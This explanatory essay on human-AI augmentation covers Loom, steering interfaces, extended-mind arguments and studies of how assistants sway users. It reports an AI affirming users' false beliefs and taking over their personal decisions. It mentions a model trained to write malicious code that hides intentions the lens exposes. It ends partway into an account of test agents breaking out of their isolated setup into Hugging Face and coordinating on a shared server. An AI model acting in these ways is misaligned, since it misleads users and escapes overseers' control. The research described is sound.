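janus used GPT-3 to explore ways of framing alignment problems, name new concepts, turn outlines into drafts and write imaginary debates between researchers. It became a running joke that when a collaborator had an idea, GPT-3 had already produced it days or months earlier. But janus also said that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and the research too difficult.

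The benefits janus emphasised were indirect. Through long sessions, they learned how language models behave and noticed odd phenomena, including mode collapse. In 2020, janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, about two years before it became widely known. The technique improves a model's answers by getting it to write out intermediate steps. They also expected the practice of working with models in long sessions to be useful with stronger models.

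This evidence is all testimony, mostly from one exceptionally committed user who worked intensively with GPT-3 for only about six months. Nobody compared janus's research with and without Loom, so we can't calculate a gain over the human alone, let alone synergy. The most impressive claim is that janus had an early insight into chain-of-thought prompting, but janus said that other heavy users of GPT-3 had it too. The insight is therefore better evidence for the value of spending hundreds of hours with a model than for the value of branching or keeping the model free of goals.

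Other people who tried the method in 2023 found that it suited fiction, where an odd turn can become part of the story, better than scientific papers, where one false claim can make the model continue as if the whole paper were bad. They also found that users who knew little about a subject struggled to write a good opening and to spot errors. This fits the experiments on human-AI teams, in which people did best where they could tell that the AI was wrong.

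Some users described psychological risks. One wrote that the barrier between his own thoughts and the generated text disappeared, much as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. He became vulnerable to hurtful things that characters said. He warned that a model will continue a gloomy line of thought for as long as the user follows it, and that users may lose sleep, particularly if they feel responsible for saving the world. janus recognised the experience and thought that only psychologically resilient people should work this way. janus also thought that seeing several continuations side by side gave some protection, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. Another user felt more like herself when she combined her thoughts with an AI's. It is unclear from these anecdotes how common either reaction is.

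### Measuring what post-training removes

The claim that post-training narrows a model's output is easier to test. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared two base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each. The base models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers. The base models slightly favoured 7, but the post-trained models favoured it so strongly that their answers were roughly ten times further from an even distribution by a standard measure. When the models produced ten numbers in a row, the larger post-trained models mostly spread them more evenly than the base model did, by avoiding repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeats,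 but this was the most common result for every post-trained model.

The models then played two games against a program that had access to their probability of making each move. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever would beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place.

| Game | Random play | Base, 8 billion | Post-trained, 8 billion | Base, 70 billion | Post-trained, 70 billion |
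|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors (% won minus % lost) | 0 | −22 | −40 to −25 | −15 | −50 to −21 |
| Hide-and-seek (% won) | 86 | 67 | 22 to 44 | 76 | 31 to 53 |

The base model did best in every comparison, though one post-trained version came close in rock-paper-scissors.

The poetry experiment is more relevant to cyborgism, because a researcher can get random numbers from an ordinary program. Three of the larger models wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five per model, and judged them on originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but it never wrote the most pleasant one, and its poems had the lowest typical rank for preference.

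Originality had almost no correlation with preference (−0.08), while pleasantness had a modest positive one (0.34). This may explain some of the narrowing, since developers often train models on what people prefer. But the contest was small. All the models also got the same simple instruction, so the results don't show what a post-trained model could do if a user asked for strange poems and rejected conventional ones.

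### Variety and wrong answers

Varied answers help a researcher only if some of them are good. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 1,024 very hard mathematics problems and compared the wording and meaning of each model's answers to the same problem. In all three model families, the base version gave more varied answers than the version post-trained to follow instructions. However, much of this variety was in wrong answers, and the base models' wrong answers differed from one another more than their correct answers did.

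Choraria and colleagues also tested two ways of using a limited number of attempts. In the first, a model made 16 separate attempts. In the second, it wrote 32 short beginnings, kept the six that looked most different from each other and tried to improve them, either by branching where it had been most uncertain or by criticising a failed attempt and trying again. The figures are the percentages of problems each model solved at least once.

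| Model | Separate attempts | Branching | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, base | 90 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen-3 4B, post-trained | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85 | 91 | 88 |
| OLMo-3 7B, post-trained | 68 | 82 | 81 |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 93 | 77 | 83 |
| Nemotron-3 30B, post-trained | 50 | 64 | 69 |

Concentrating on a few beginnings badly hurt two of the three base models, but it either helped the post-trained models or made little difference to them. The first column isn't a fair comparison of base and post-trained models, because post-trained Nemotron often reached its text limit.

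Narrowing down to one approach too early can be a mistake. Suppose that an average attempt succeeds 10% of the time and an attempt using the best approach succeeds 30% of the time. Sixteen separate attempts then solve the problem with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If the best approach turns up in 30% of attempts, seven attempts give a 92% chance of seeing it, and using it for the other nine then solves the problem with probability 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. But if it turns up in only 10% of attempts, a 90% chance of seeing it takes 22 attempts, more than the 16 available. A model with more varied output tends to spread its attempts over more approaches, so each one turns up less often.

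The calculation assumes that someone can recognise the best approach when it appears. In the experiment, a crude rule chose the beginnings by how different they were. A Loom user chooses by reading them, and Choraria and colleagues expect highly varied models to need a better guide of this kind. The results support the division of labour in cyborgism if the person has good judgment. They also suggest looking at many beginnings before following one for long. A computer can check most mathematical answers but not a new idea about alignment, so the person's judgment would matter more in alignment research and be harder to verify.

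### From Loom to Pantheon

Kees and the engineer Sofia Vanhanen later built Pantheon, which reverses the usual roles by having the AI prompt the person. Their announcement, *Pantheon Interface* (2024), describes a user who types her thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, while AI characters comment and ask questions. The aim is to get her to think of things she would otherwise miss.

Kees and Vanhanen had wanted base models to play these characters. Some prompts worked well, but the characters produced nonsense as soon as they had to respond to text unlike the prompt. Pantheon therefore used post-trained models for the characters and a base model only to predict the user's next thought.

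This change also moved some of the selection from the person to the machine. Each standard character lists many possible comments, narrows them down, and shows the user one. A user who looked at the hidden lists often preferred questions the character had discarded. The developers had noticed the same problem. They had favoured surprising comments because mode collapse otherwise made the characters repeat themselves, but a person sometimes needs an obvious question. In Loom, the user would have seen the alternatives without looking for them.

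Pantheon's developers expected to move on to other projects, and Vanhanen is now chief technology officer of Mosaic Labs. Versions of Loom still exist, including the *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, which adds branching to a popular note-taking program. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page, which collects the forum's posts on the topic, was still a stub in June 2026, and its newest entry was about whole brain emulation. The programme seems to have split into separate projects without anyone running a controlled test of it.

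### Who can still use the method

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen-3, OLMo-3 and Nemotron-3. West and Potts ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama models on four workstation graphics cards. Access to the base versions of the most capable commercial models is much more restricted, and most people only use post-trained models. In 2023, OpenAI told applicants to its researcher programme that a limited group studying alignment or the effects of AI could use the GPT-4 base model.

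Researchers who practice cyborgism therefore give up more than they did in 2023. GPT-3 and its successors were poor agents then, so a researcher lost little by using a base model. Companies have since filled the four gaps well enough to sell agents that carry out whole programming projects. A researcher who uses a base model now usually has to settle for a weaker model as well, and her choice does little to delay the development of agents.

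As a compromise, some early users had generated many ideas with a GPT-3 base model, then developed the best ones with a post-trained version of GPT-4, which was better at reasoning and facts. Branching also works with post-trained models alone, although the branches are more alike. Users tried to compensate by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, but too high a temperature produced gibberish. West and Potts found that the post-trained models' bias in choosing numbers persisted after they took temperature into account.

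Base models are probably most useful today at the start of a project, when a researcher wants unusual ways to frame a question and can easily discard bad ones. Once she has chosen a direction, a post-trained model is likely to be more useful for working out the details.

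## Steering a model through its internal representations

A Loom user controls a model by selecting and editing passages of its text. A person can also intervene before the model produces a word, when it computes long lists of numbers that represent, among other things, the subject and tone of the text. With the right interface, she can read some of these numbers and change them without writing a request.

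### The font tool

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) demonstrated the idea with a tool for designing fonts. A picture of one letter at 64 × 64 pixels consists of 4,096 numbers. Their model, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, could draw a letter from only 40 numbers. The tool found the change in these 40 numbers that makes letters bolder by averaging the numbers for a set of bold fonts and subtracting the average for a set of non-bold ones. The result was a "bolding vector", a direction in the model's space. The more of this vector the tool added to a font, the bolder the letters became. The same method gave controls for slant and width. Users could also create their own control by dragging five to ten examples of each style into two boxes.

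When the user makes a capital A bolder, the font tool lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly, because thickening every line equally would soon fill the hole in the letter. The model learned this practice from professional fonts. The slider gives the user some of an expert's technique, but she decides how bold the letters should be. Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would learn to think in such operations, as Photoshop users do, instead of handing the whole design to a machine.

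When a user of the tool pushed the boldness too far, edges became rough and the small strokes at the ends of letters began to disappear. In some models of faces, a "smile vector" also made people look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. Carter and Nielsen doubted that one vector could suit every font and expected much better methods within a few years, but nine years later researchers still use nearly the same method on language models.

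### Changing a language model's state

Activation steering changes a model's output by altering its internal numerical state while it runs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, the state h, for every word or word fragment. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as formal and informal emails.
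2. Run the model on both sets and record h at one layer.
3. Subtract the average for the informal emails from the average for the formal ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction v.
4. While the model writes, replace h at that layer with h + αv. A positive α makes the text more formal and a negative α less formal.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds three precautions to this method. It finds v using half of its 100 test items and evaluates it on the other half. The model always picks its most likely next word, so chance can't explain a difference between two outputs. A run with α = 0 serves as a control.

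Real states contain thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom has one clear meaning. But suppose there were only two, the first for formality and the second for warmth, and that both stay between 0 and 6 in ordinary text. The formal emails average (5, 1) and the informal ones (1, 4). The difference is (4, −3), which has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, so v = (0.8, −0.6). If the state for the user's draft is (2, 3), steering has these effects:

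| α | h + αv | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | No change |
| 2 | (3.6, 1.8) | More formal and somewhat colder |
| 5 | (6, 0) | As formal and cold as ordinary text ever gets |
| 10 | (10, −3) | Repetition or nonsense |

The user wanted only more formality, but the text also lost warmth because the formal emails in the sample happened to be colder. The smile vector had an unintended effect for the same reason. At α = 10, the later layers receive a state unlike any they handled in training, so the text breaks down instead of becoming even more formal.

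A sparse autoencoder can find directions without anyone choosing two sets of texts. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite h as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild h from that list. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries)

where ĥ is the rebuilt state and λ is the penalty for each nonzero entry. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as baseball. Researchers call these entries features, and usually have another language model label them by looking at text that activates them.

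In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features each. To steer a model, they held one feature at a fixed value, rebuilt the state, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. They took this procedure from Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, and Claude brought up the bridge in answers about unrelated subjects.

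### What a person can see and adjust

The simplest internal quantity to display is the probability of each possible next word. If "raises" has a probability of 0.46 and "lowers" 0.44, a finished sentence that uses one won't show that the other was almost as likely. A user who sees both figures can check the fact or explore both continuations. If she instead asks the model how sure it is, the answer is just more generated text and may not match the probabilities.

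An interface can also show how a prediction develops from layer to layer. The logit lens does this by treating an intermediate layer's state as if it were the final layer's and converting it into a score for each word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this method less reliable in earlier layers. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, first corrects the state using the average effect of a small change at that layer on the model's later output, measured over 1,000 texts.

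In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". The last layers then predicted the rest of the word. A user could look for such intermediate steps to check whether the model reached an answer the way she expected. If she asked the model for an explanation instead, it might not describe what the model computed. But a prediction that settles early can still be wrong. The lens also shows mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its basic form can only show concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

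Labelled features can show what influenced a decision. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents an interface for a program that classifies text as written by a person or an AI. The interface displays the most influential features as cards. Each card shows the feature's label, a score for the label's quality and the feature's contribution to the classification. When the user points at a card, the interface highlights the words that activated that feature.

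The highlighting is important because labels can mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined a feature that seemed good at distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. Given one text of each kind, it scored ChatGPT's higher about 82% of the time. But it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that collection were more likely to end with a full stop. Anyone who had labelled the feature "AI writing" would have been wrong, and would have seen why from the highlighted full stops.

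If the interface has a slider for each feature, the user can move it to test the feature's label. If raising a "baseball" feature reliably brings baseball into the text, the label describes something the feature causes. Sliders also allow finer adjustments than most prompts. A prompt for "slightly more formal" text doesn't specify how much more formal, but with a slider the user can try several settings and return to the exact one she liked.

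### Steering compared with prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could get a model to include a given concept in its answers. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two small Google models. Another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. The table averages the scores over the two layers.

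| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Further training on examples (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Direction trained specifically for steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting did best on both models. It also did better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while steering did not, so the gap may be even wider on today's much larger models. Increasing α made every steering method worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues note that this is consistent with Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of feature steering.

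Poor labels were part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them with the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and chose a separate α for each feature. On several forums, their features then scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. This shows that a well-chosen feature can steer effectively, but a user may not find one for the change she wants. Jørgensen and Hansen add that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts. That is a fair scientific point, but a user benefits from that training and has little reason to give it up. They also call feature steering "controlled" damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

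The results also depend on what a person wants to change. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which takes factual knowledge. Steered text scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted text.

More selective interventions might do less damage. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they swapped the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest of the model's internal state unchanged, it answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

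They then split ordinary concept vectors, made by subtracting averages, into two parts. The part that the lens directions could express made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder at equal strength worked 5% of the time. Most of an ordinary steering vector therefore seems to contribute little to what the model reports, though it may affect other things, and leaving it out could reduce side effects. However, the swaps were tested on short answers, and a vector that changes one word cleanly might still degrade longer text.

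### What users gained

None of these results shows whether people work better with such controls. Two small studies with users give some indication.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents an interface for revising drafts. The interface has a small model write 30 responses to the same prompt, finds up to three directions in which the model's internal states vary most across those responses, and turns each into a labelled slider. For an urgent message about a software crash, the sliders were urgency, formality and directness. Sixteen people did the same five revision tasks with sliders and with written instructions.

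| | Sliders | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.2 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| Median effort (out of 7) | 2 | 6 |
| Median rating of own success (out of 7) | 6 | 6 |

All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't think how to put this into words, and liked a slider labelled "Dissonance". The sliders may have helped people recognise preferences they already had, or they may have suggested new ones.

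The study measured time, actions and opinions but not the quality of the finished texts. Participants were lukewarm about whether the sliders changed only what their labels described (median 4.5 out of 7). Most managed the side effects with a view that marked every change from the original draft. Sliders also can't replace prompts entirely. In an earlier test of the same method for finding directions, the top two directions covered only about 44% of the stylistic changes people had asked for.

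*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots with 14 people, who used them to plan things like gifts and restaurant visits. One chatbot had a slider, for example from budget to luxury, and another took only prompts. The slider chatbot's answers matched the preferences people had stated beforehand more closely, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.11 for prompting. However, the analysis appears to have counted each turn of a conversation separately, and turns in one conversation are not independent, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. People did not feel significantly more satisfied or in control with the slider. Five of the 14 gave their highest rating for likely future use to a version that adjusted the steering for them, based on their messages.

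Sliders might save users effort even if they didn't change the model's internals. Mallavarapu and Gu describe an earlier system, Malleable Prompting, that turns preferences a user has already written down into sliders. A language model could also suggest the dimensions and rewrite the prompt whenever the user moves a slider. The *DimSteer* study didn't include such a version, so it can't show that the benefit came from steering the internal state. Given how well prompting does in *AxBench*, sliders that rewrite the prompt might produce better text than sliders that steer the internal state.

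Reading a model's internal state is harder to replace, because that state can contain information that the output leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, and found the words "secretly" and "trick". A user who asked such a model about its intentions might get a reassuring answer, but she can use the lens only if she has access to the model's internals. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the technique. For the most capable commercial models, outsiders depend on the companies to offer it.

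## Whether the person is still the one deciding

Sliders and branching text give a person more ways to steer a model, but she may still not decide where the work goes. In their LessWrong post on cyborgism, Kees and janus claimed that in a cyborg "the human is the only one steering". They reasoned that an agent's preferences direct its thinking through nudges at critical points, which add up because they all push the same way. In their view, a base model has no such preferences, so any consistent direction has to come from the person.

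The AI researcher David Krueger replied that we don't know how to say whether a person keeps control of the cyborg she joins. She might be in control, the machine might be, or control might lie somewhere in between, and he thought only the first case was likely to be sufficiently aligned. Another commenter expected the combination to develop a goal that neither the person nor the machine had before. A third said the claim was not always true, because the model also steers as it writes the text between human choices. Kees and janus had already acknowledged a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because nobody had made the relevant intuitions precise.

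### Three conditions for remaining the agent

One way to make them more precise is to ask what a person needs in order to remain the agent. Three conditions seem necessary:

1. No goal other than her own slants the options she chooses from.
2. She understands the options well enough to choose for reasons.
3. She would notice if the work drifted away from what she wants, and she would correct it.

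The researcher reviewing studies of school start times selects every passage herself from those an AI offers. But if the tool's supplier also sells timetabling software and every passage favours a new timetable, the supplier has made part of the choice for her. If two passages differ only in a statistical correction she has never heard of, her choice between them doesn't reflect her judgment. And if the review becomes a little more enthusiastic with every session, she needs a chance to compare it with what she originally thought the evidence supported.

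A slant can also arise without anyone intending it. A base model might play down studies that found no effect because the papers in its training data do. This would mislead the researcher, as a badly stocked library would, without putting anyone else in charge. But she will have trouble telling whether a slant is intended, and a post-trained model's habits partly reflect what its developers chose to reward.

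### Why counting choices doesn't settle it

One way to measure how much of a text comes from a person is to count the bits of information their choices supply. If a Loom user picks one of eight possible next paragraphs, and was equally likely to pick any of them, her choice supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. A 500-character paragraph therefore holds about 500 bits, of which she has supplied 0.6%. Her share is the same after twenty paragraphs, when she has supplied 60 bits out of about 10,000.

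A person can decide an outcome while supplying very little of the information in it. Someone who asks a model to answer a job offer supplies one bit by choosing between a letter that accepts and a letter that declines. The model supplies hundreds of bits of polite wording, but the person has still made the decision. Ashby made this point about small selections that set off larger ones.

janus described both the power and the limits of such choices. By selecting continuations, they could bring a story round to almost anything they wanted, but they could control only a few things at once. One story produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", which put into words the interface janus had been trying to design. janus had steered towards a revelation about that problem, but had not chosen the story's premises or expected a manual.

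Counting bits can also overstate the person's role. If she picks one of eight continuations by rolling a die, she supplies the same three bits but no judgment. She also can't correct a slant by choosing among options that all share it. Suppose 95% of a model's passages play down the one study that found no effect. The chance that all eight do so is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If every passage the model writes has this slant, she could generate 100 and supply 6.6 bits by choosing one, and the study would still get too little weight. She would have to write a sentence of her own or look elsewhere to correct it.

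### The whispering earring

An imaginary case helps separate the conditions. In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott, 2012), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an earring that whispers advice to its wearer. Its first advice is always to take the earring off. If she keeps it on, it advises her on major decisions, then on what to have for breakfast, and finally on single muscle movements. The advice always serves her happiness and is better than what she would have thought of. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following it. Most became rich and much loved, but priests preparing their bodies for burial found that the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most deliberate thinking, had wasted away.

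In the story, the earring serves no goals but the wearer's, yet she stops understanding its advice. She can weigh "Become a soldier," but an instruction to contract her biceps by 35% is part of a plan she never sees. By the end, if the earring began to serve someone else, she would not be able to tell and would go on obeying. Her lack of regret is therefore poor evidence that she is in control, because a wearer who could no longer judge the advice would have no regrets either.

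A 2026 essay, *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, defends the earring. It argues that if the wearer's neocortex has wasted away and she still loves her family and pursues her old goals, the information that makes her who she is must now be in the earring, so she has moved to better hardware. The essay adds that nobody consciously works out the muscle movements for speech, and that people who take medication for attention disorders usually feel it helps them do what they already wanted to do. It interprets the earring's first advice as a warning that lets people refuse.

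One reply to the essay was that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the engine Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess. Another was that the earring can't simply be a copy of its wearer, because it makes better decisions than she would have made to achieve the same goals. Both sides could be partly right, since her goals may survive in the earring, as the essay argues, even if she no longer decides anything herself. Whether that is a loss depends on how much she cares about deciding, as opposed to having things turn out well. People using real AI systems have a further reason to care about deciding, because no system is guaranteed to always be right.

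As a compromise, a reader of the original story suggested wearing the earring for a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever told him to do something for which he could see no plausible reason. His rule protects his understanding and his ability to notice a drift, but he would miss out on good advice that he doesn't understand.

### When a tool is part of the person

Perhaps the question of who decides is badly posed, because the tool may be part of the person. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. Their example is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps and often press a button to rotate a shape just to see whether it fits. Selecting the button and rotating the shape takes about 300 milliseconds,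 while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. If a brain implant did the rotating, we would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

Clark and Chalmers extended the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, so they concluded that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. *The Extended Mind* lists four features that support counting the notebook as part of his mind: it is always there, he can consult it easily, he automatically accepts what it contains, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past.

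This gives some support to the idea that a cyborg's AI part can be as much her own as her memory. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the same view to current AI and holds that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature. The earring also meets all but the last of these standards. It is always there, its advice comes at once, and the wearer acts on it automatically, but she never considered the advice before receiving it.

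But a tool can be part of a person's mind without being under her control, because the automatic trust that makes it part of her mind also makes her less likely to check it. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake as the museum's address, and so walks to the wrong place. Suppose instead that a shopkeeper on 51st Street secretly changed the entry in Otto's notebook. Otto would walk past the shop whenever he wanted to see the museum, and the notebook would work for him exactly as it did before. His trust is reasonable only as long as he writes the entries himself.

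Most of what a language model offers is new to its user, so it is more like advice than like Otto's notes. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places creation with such models between a process that the person steers from within and one that extends into her tools. A writer who stops mid-sentence and accepts the model's ending may get what she was about to write or something she merely doesn't object to, and she may be unable to say which.

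### Influence through suggestions

Experiments have shown that suggestions can change what people think as well as what they write. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Independent judges found that people with the assistant wrote more in favour of its side, and their views also leaned further that way in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

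Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, later ran two experiments on other social issues, with about 2,600 people in total. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and warning people about the bias did not change the effect. Participants could reject every suggestion, so each sentence in their posts was formally their own choice, but most were again unaware that the suggestions were biased. The experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

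Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for loss of control in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on her values. The researchers call what they rated "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows the user's values or what she did next.

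Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates were much higher for personal subjects when the researchers included moderate cases:

| Subject of the conversation | Moderate or severe risk of any kind |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
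| Software development | under 1% |

Some users asked what to write to a romantic interest and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Many seemed to use the messages word for word and came back for the next one. Some asked whether they were in the wrong, and the AI declared a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users rarely objected. False beliefs usually grew when a user proposed an idea, such as being under surveillance, the AI emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Less often, the AI invented the false claim itself. The AI tended to agree with users, which training on their approval can encourage.

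Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Most people in the first group kept those beliefs, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. People in the second group often regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". This contrast is partly a product of the method, because the researchers could identify an action as contrary to someone's values mainly when that person expressed regret. The second figure therefore leaves out people who never noticed or never came back to complain.

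Users' ratings also suggest that many people don't notice or don't mind. In a separate collection of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. The share of risky conversations in this collection grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but it may be a change in who gives ratings.

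The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, and the figures in the table depend on the boundary between them. The study also has no comparison group, and some users would have believed in the conspiracy or sent a regrettable message without any AI. The study shows that people sometimes hand over personal decisions and are pleased with the result, but the evidence that a model can change people's views comes from the writing experiments.

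### Keeping the choice with the person

Since warnings didn't help, the more promising remedies change how people get their options.

If a person records her own decision before she sees the AI's view, she can tell whether the AI has changed her mind and ask whether it gave her a good reason. The clinicians in the medical data sets that Campagner and colleagues studied decided first, but some still gave up correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones, and others kept wrong diagnoses when the AI was right. None of these data sets included clinicians who saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from them how much deciding first helped. Deciding first works better for a diagnosis than for an essay, where the person may not know what she thinks until she has written some of it. She could still write down her conclusion in a sentence and compare it with the finished text.

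Asking one source for more options can't remove its slant, but consulting several independent sources helps. Suppose each of three tools has a 60% chance of leaving out an important objection. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all three leave it out is about 22% (0.6³). If they always leave it out together, the chance stays at 60%. Models trained on similar text and ratings probably have many omissions in common. A colleague, an older book or the researcher's own notes may therefore add more than a third chatbot.

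Showing many alternatives at once may also help. The evidence is janus's own experience with Loom, where seeing alternatives gave some protection, though passages that felt true still influenced janus. Showing alternatives would most help users who treat a single answer as a verdict. But if eight continuations all described a partner as toxic, showing them together could make things worse, because they would look like eight opinions.

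Developers can also change what models offer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations in which a user invited the AI to take over a judgment or decision, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then selected replies with a preference model, a program that developers use in training to score answers the way people would. Selecting for higher scores did not change the share of replies that took over from the user, even though the developers had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The 32 replies often included some that helped the user work out her own view, so a different scoring rule could have favoured those. A company that adopted such a rule might get lower user ratings, at least in the short term.

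## The argument that keeping humans as the agents is safer

A biased writing assistant can change its user's mind, but she still has to do the acting. Proponents of augmentation regard this as its main safety advantage over autonomous AI. Their argument needs five premises:

1. The gravest danger comes from AI systems that pursue goals of their own by acting.
2. An AI that only supplies material to a person does not do this.
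3. The person's choices are a real check on what the AI supplies.
4. The person's aims are acceptable, and stay acceptable when her power grows.
5. Human-AI teams of this kind are capable enough to be worth using.

Kees and janus, who proposed cyborgism, relied mainly on the first three. They expected powerful autonomous agents to take control of humanity's long-term future unless people coordinated to prevent it. The physicist Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He recommends "Tool AI", which avoids that combination, and expects it to be capable enough to transform medicine and science.

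Few people defend the premise about human aims openly, though many proposals assume it. Bush, Licklider and Engelbart had scientists and engineers in mind, and Kees and janus wanted to help alignment researchers. Aguirre comes closest to defending it when he argues that societies can govern the risks of AI tools, as they can those of other powerful technologies.

If the first three premises are true, augmentation avoids one danger. Claiming that it is safe overall also requires the premise about human aims, and recommending it in place of autonomous agents requires the premise about capability.

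### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about the danger of autonomous agents comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It left out the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' maximum ability.

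Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the specified flaw could never reveal the flag. It began leaving messages for other agents on a server they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board.

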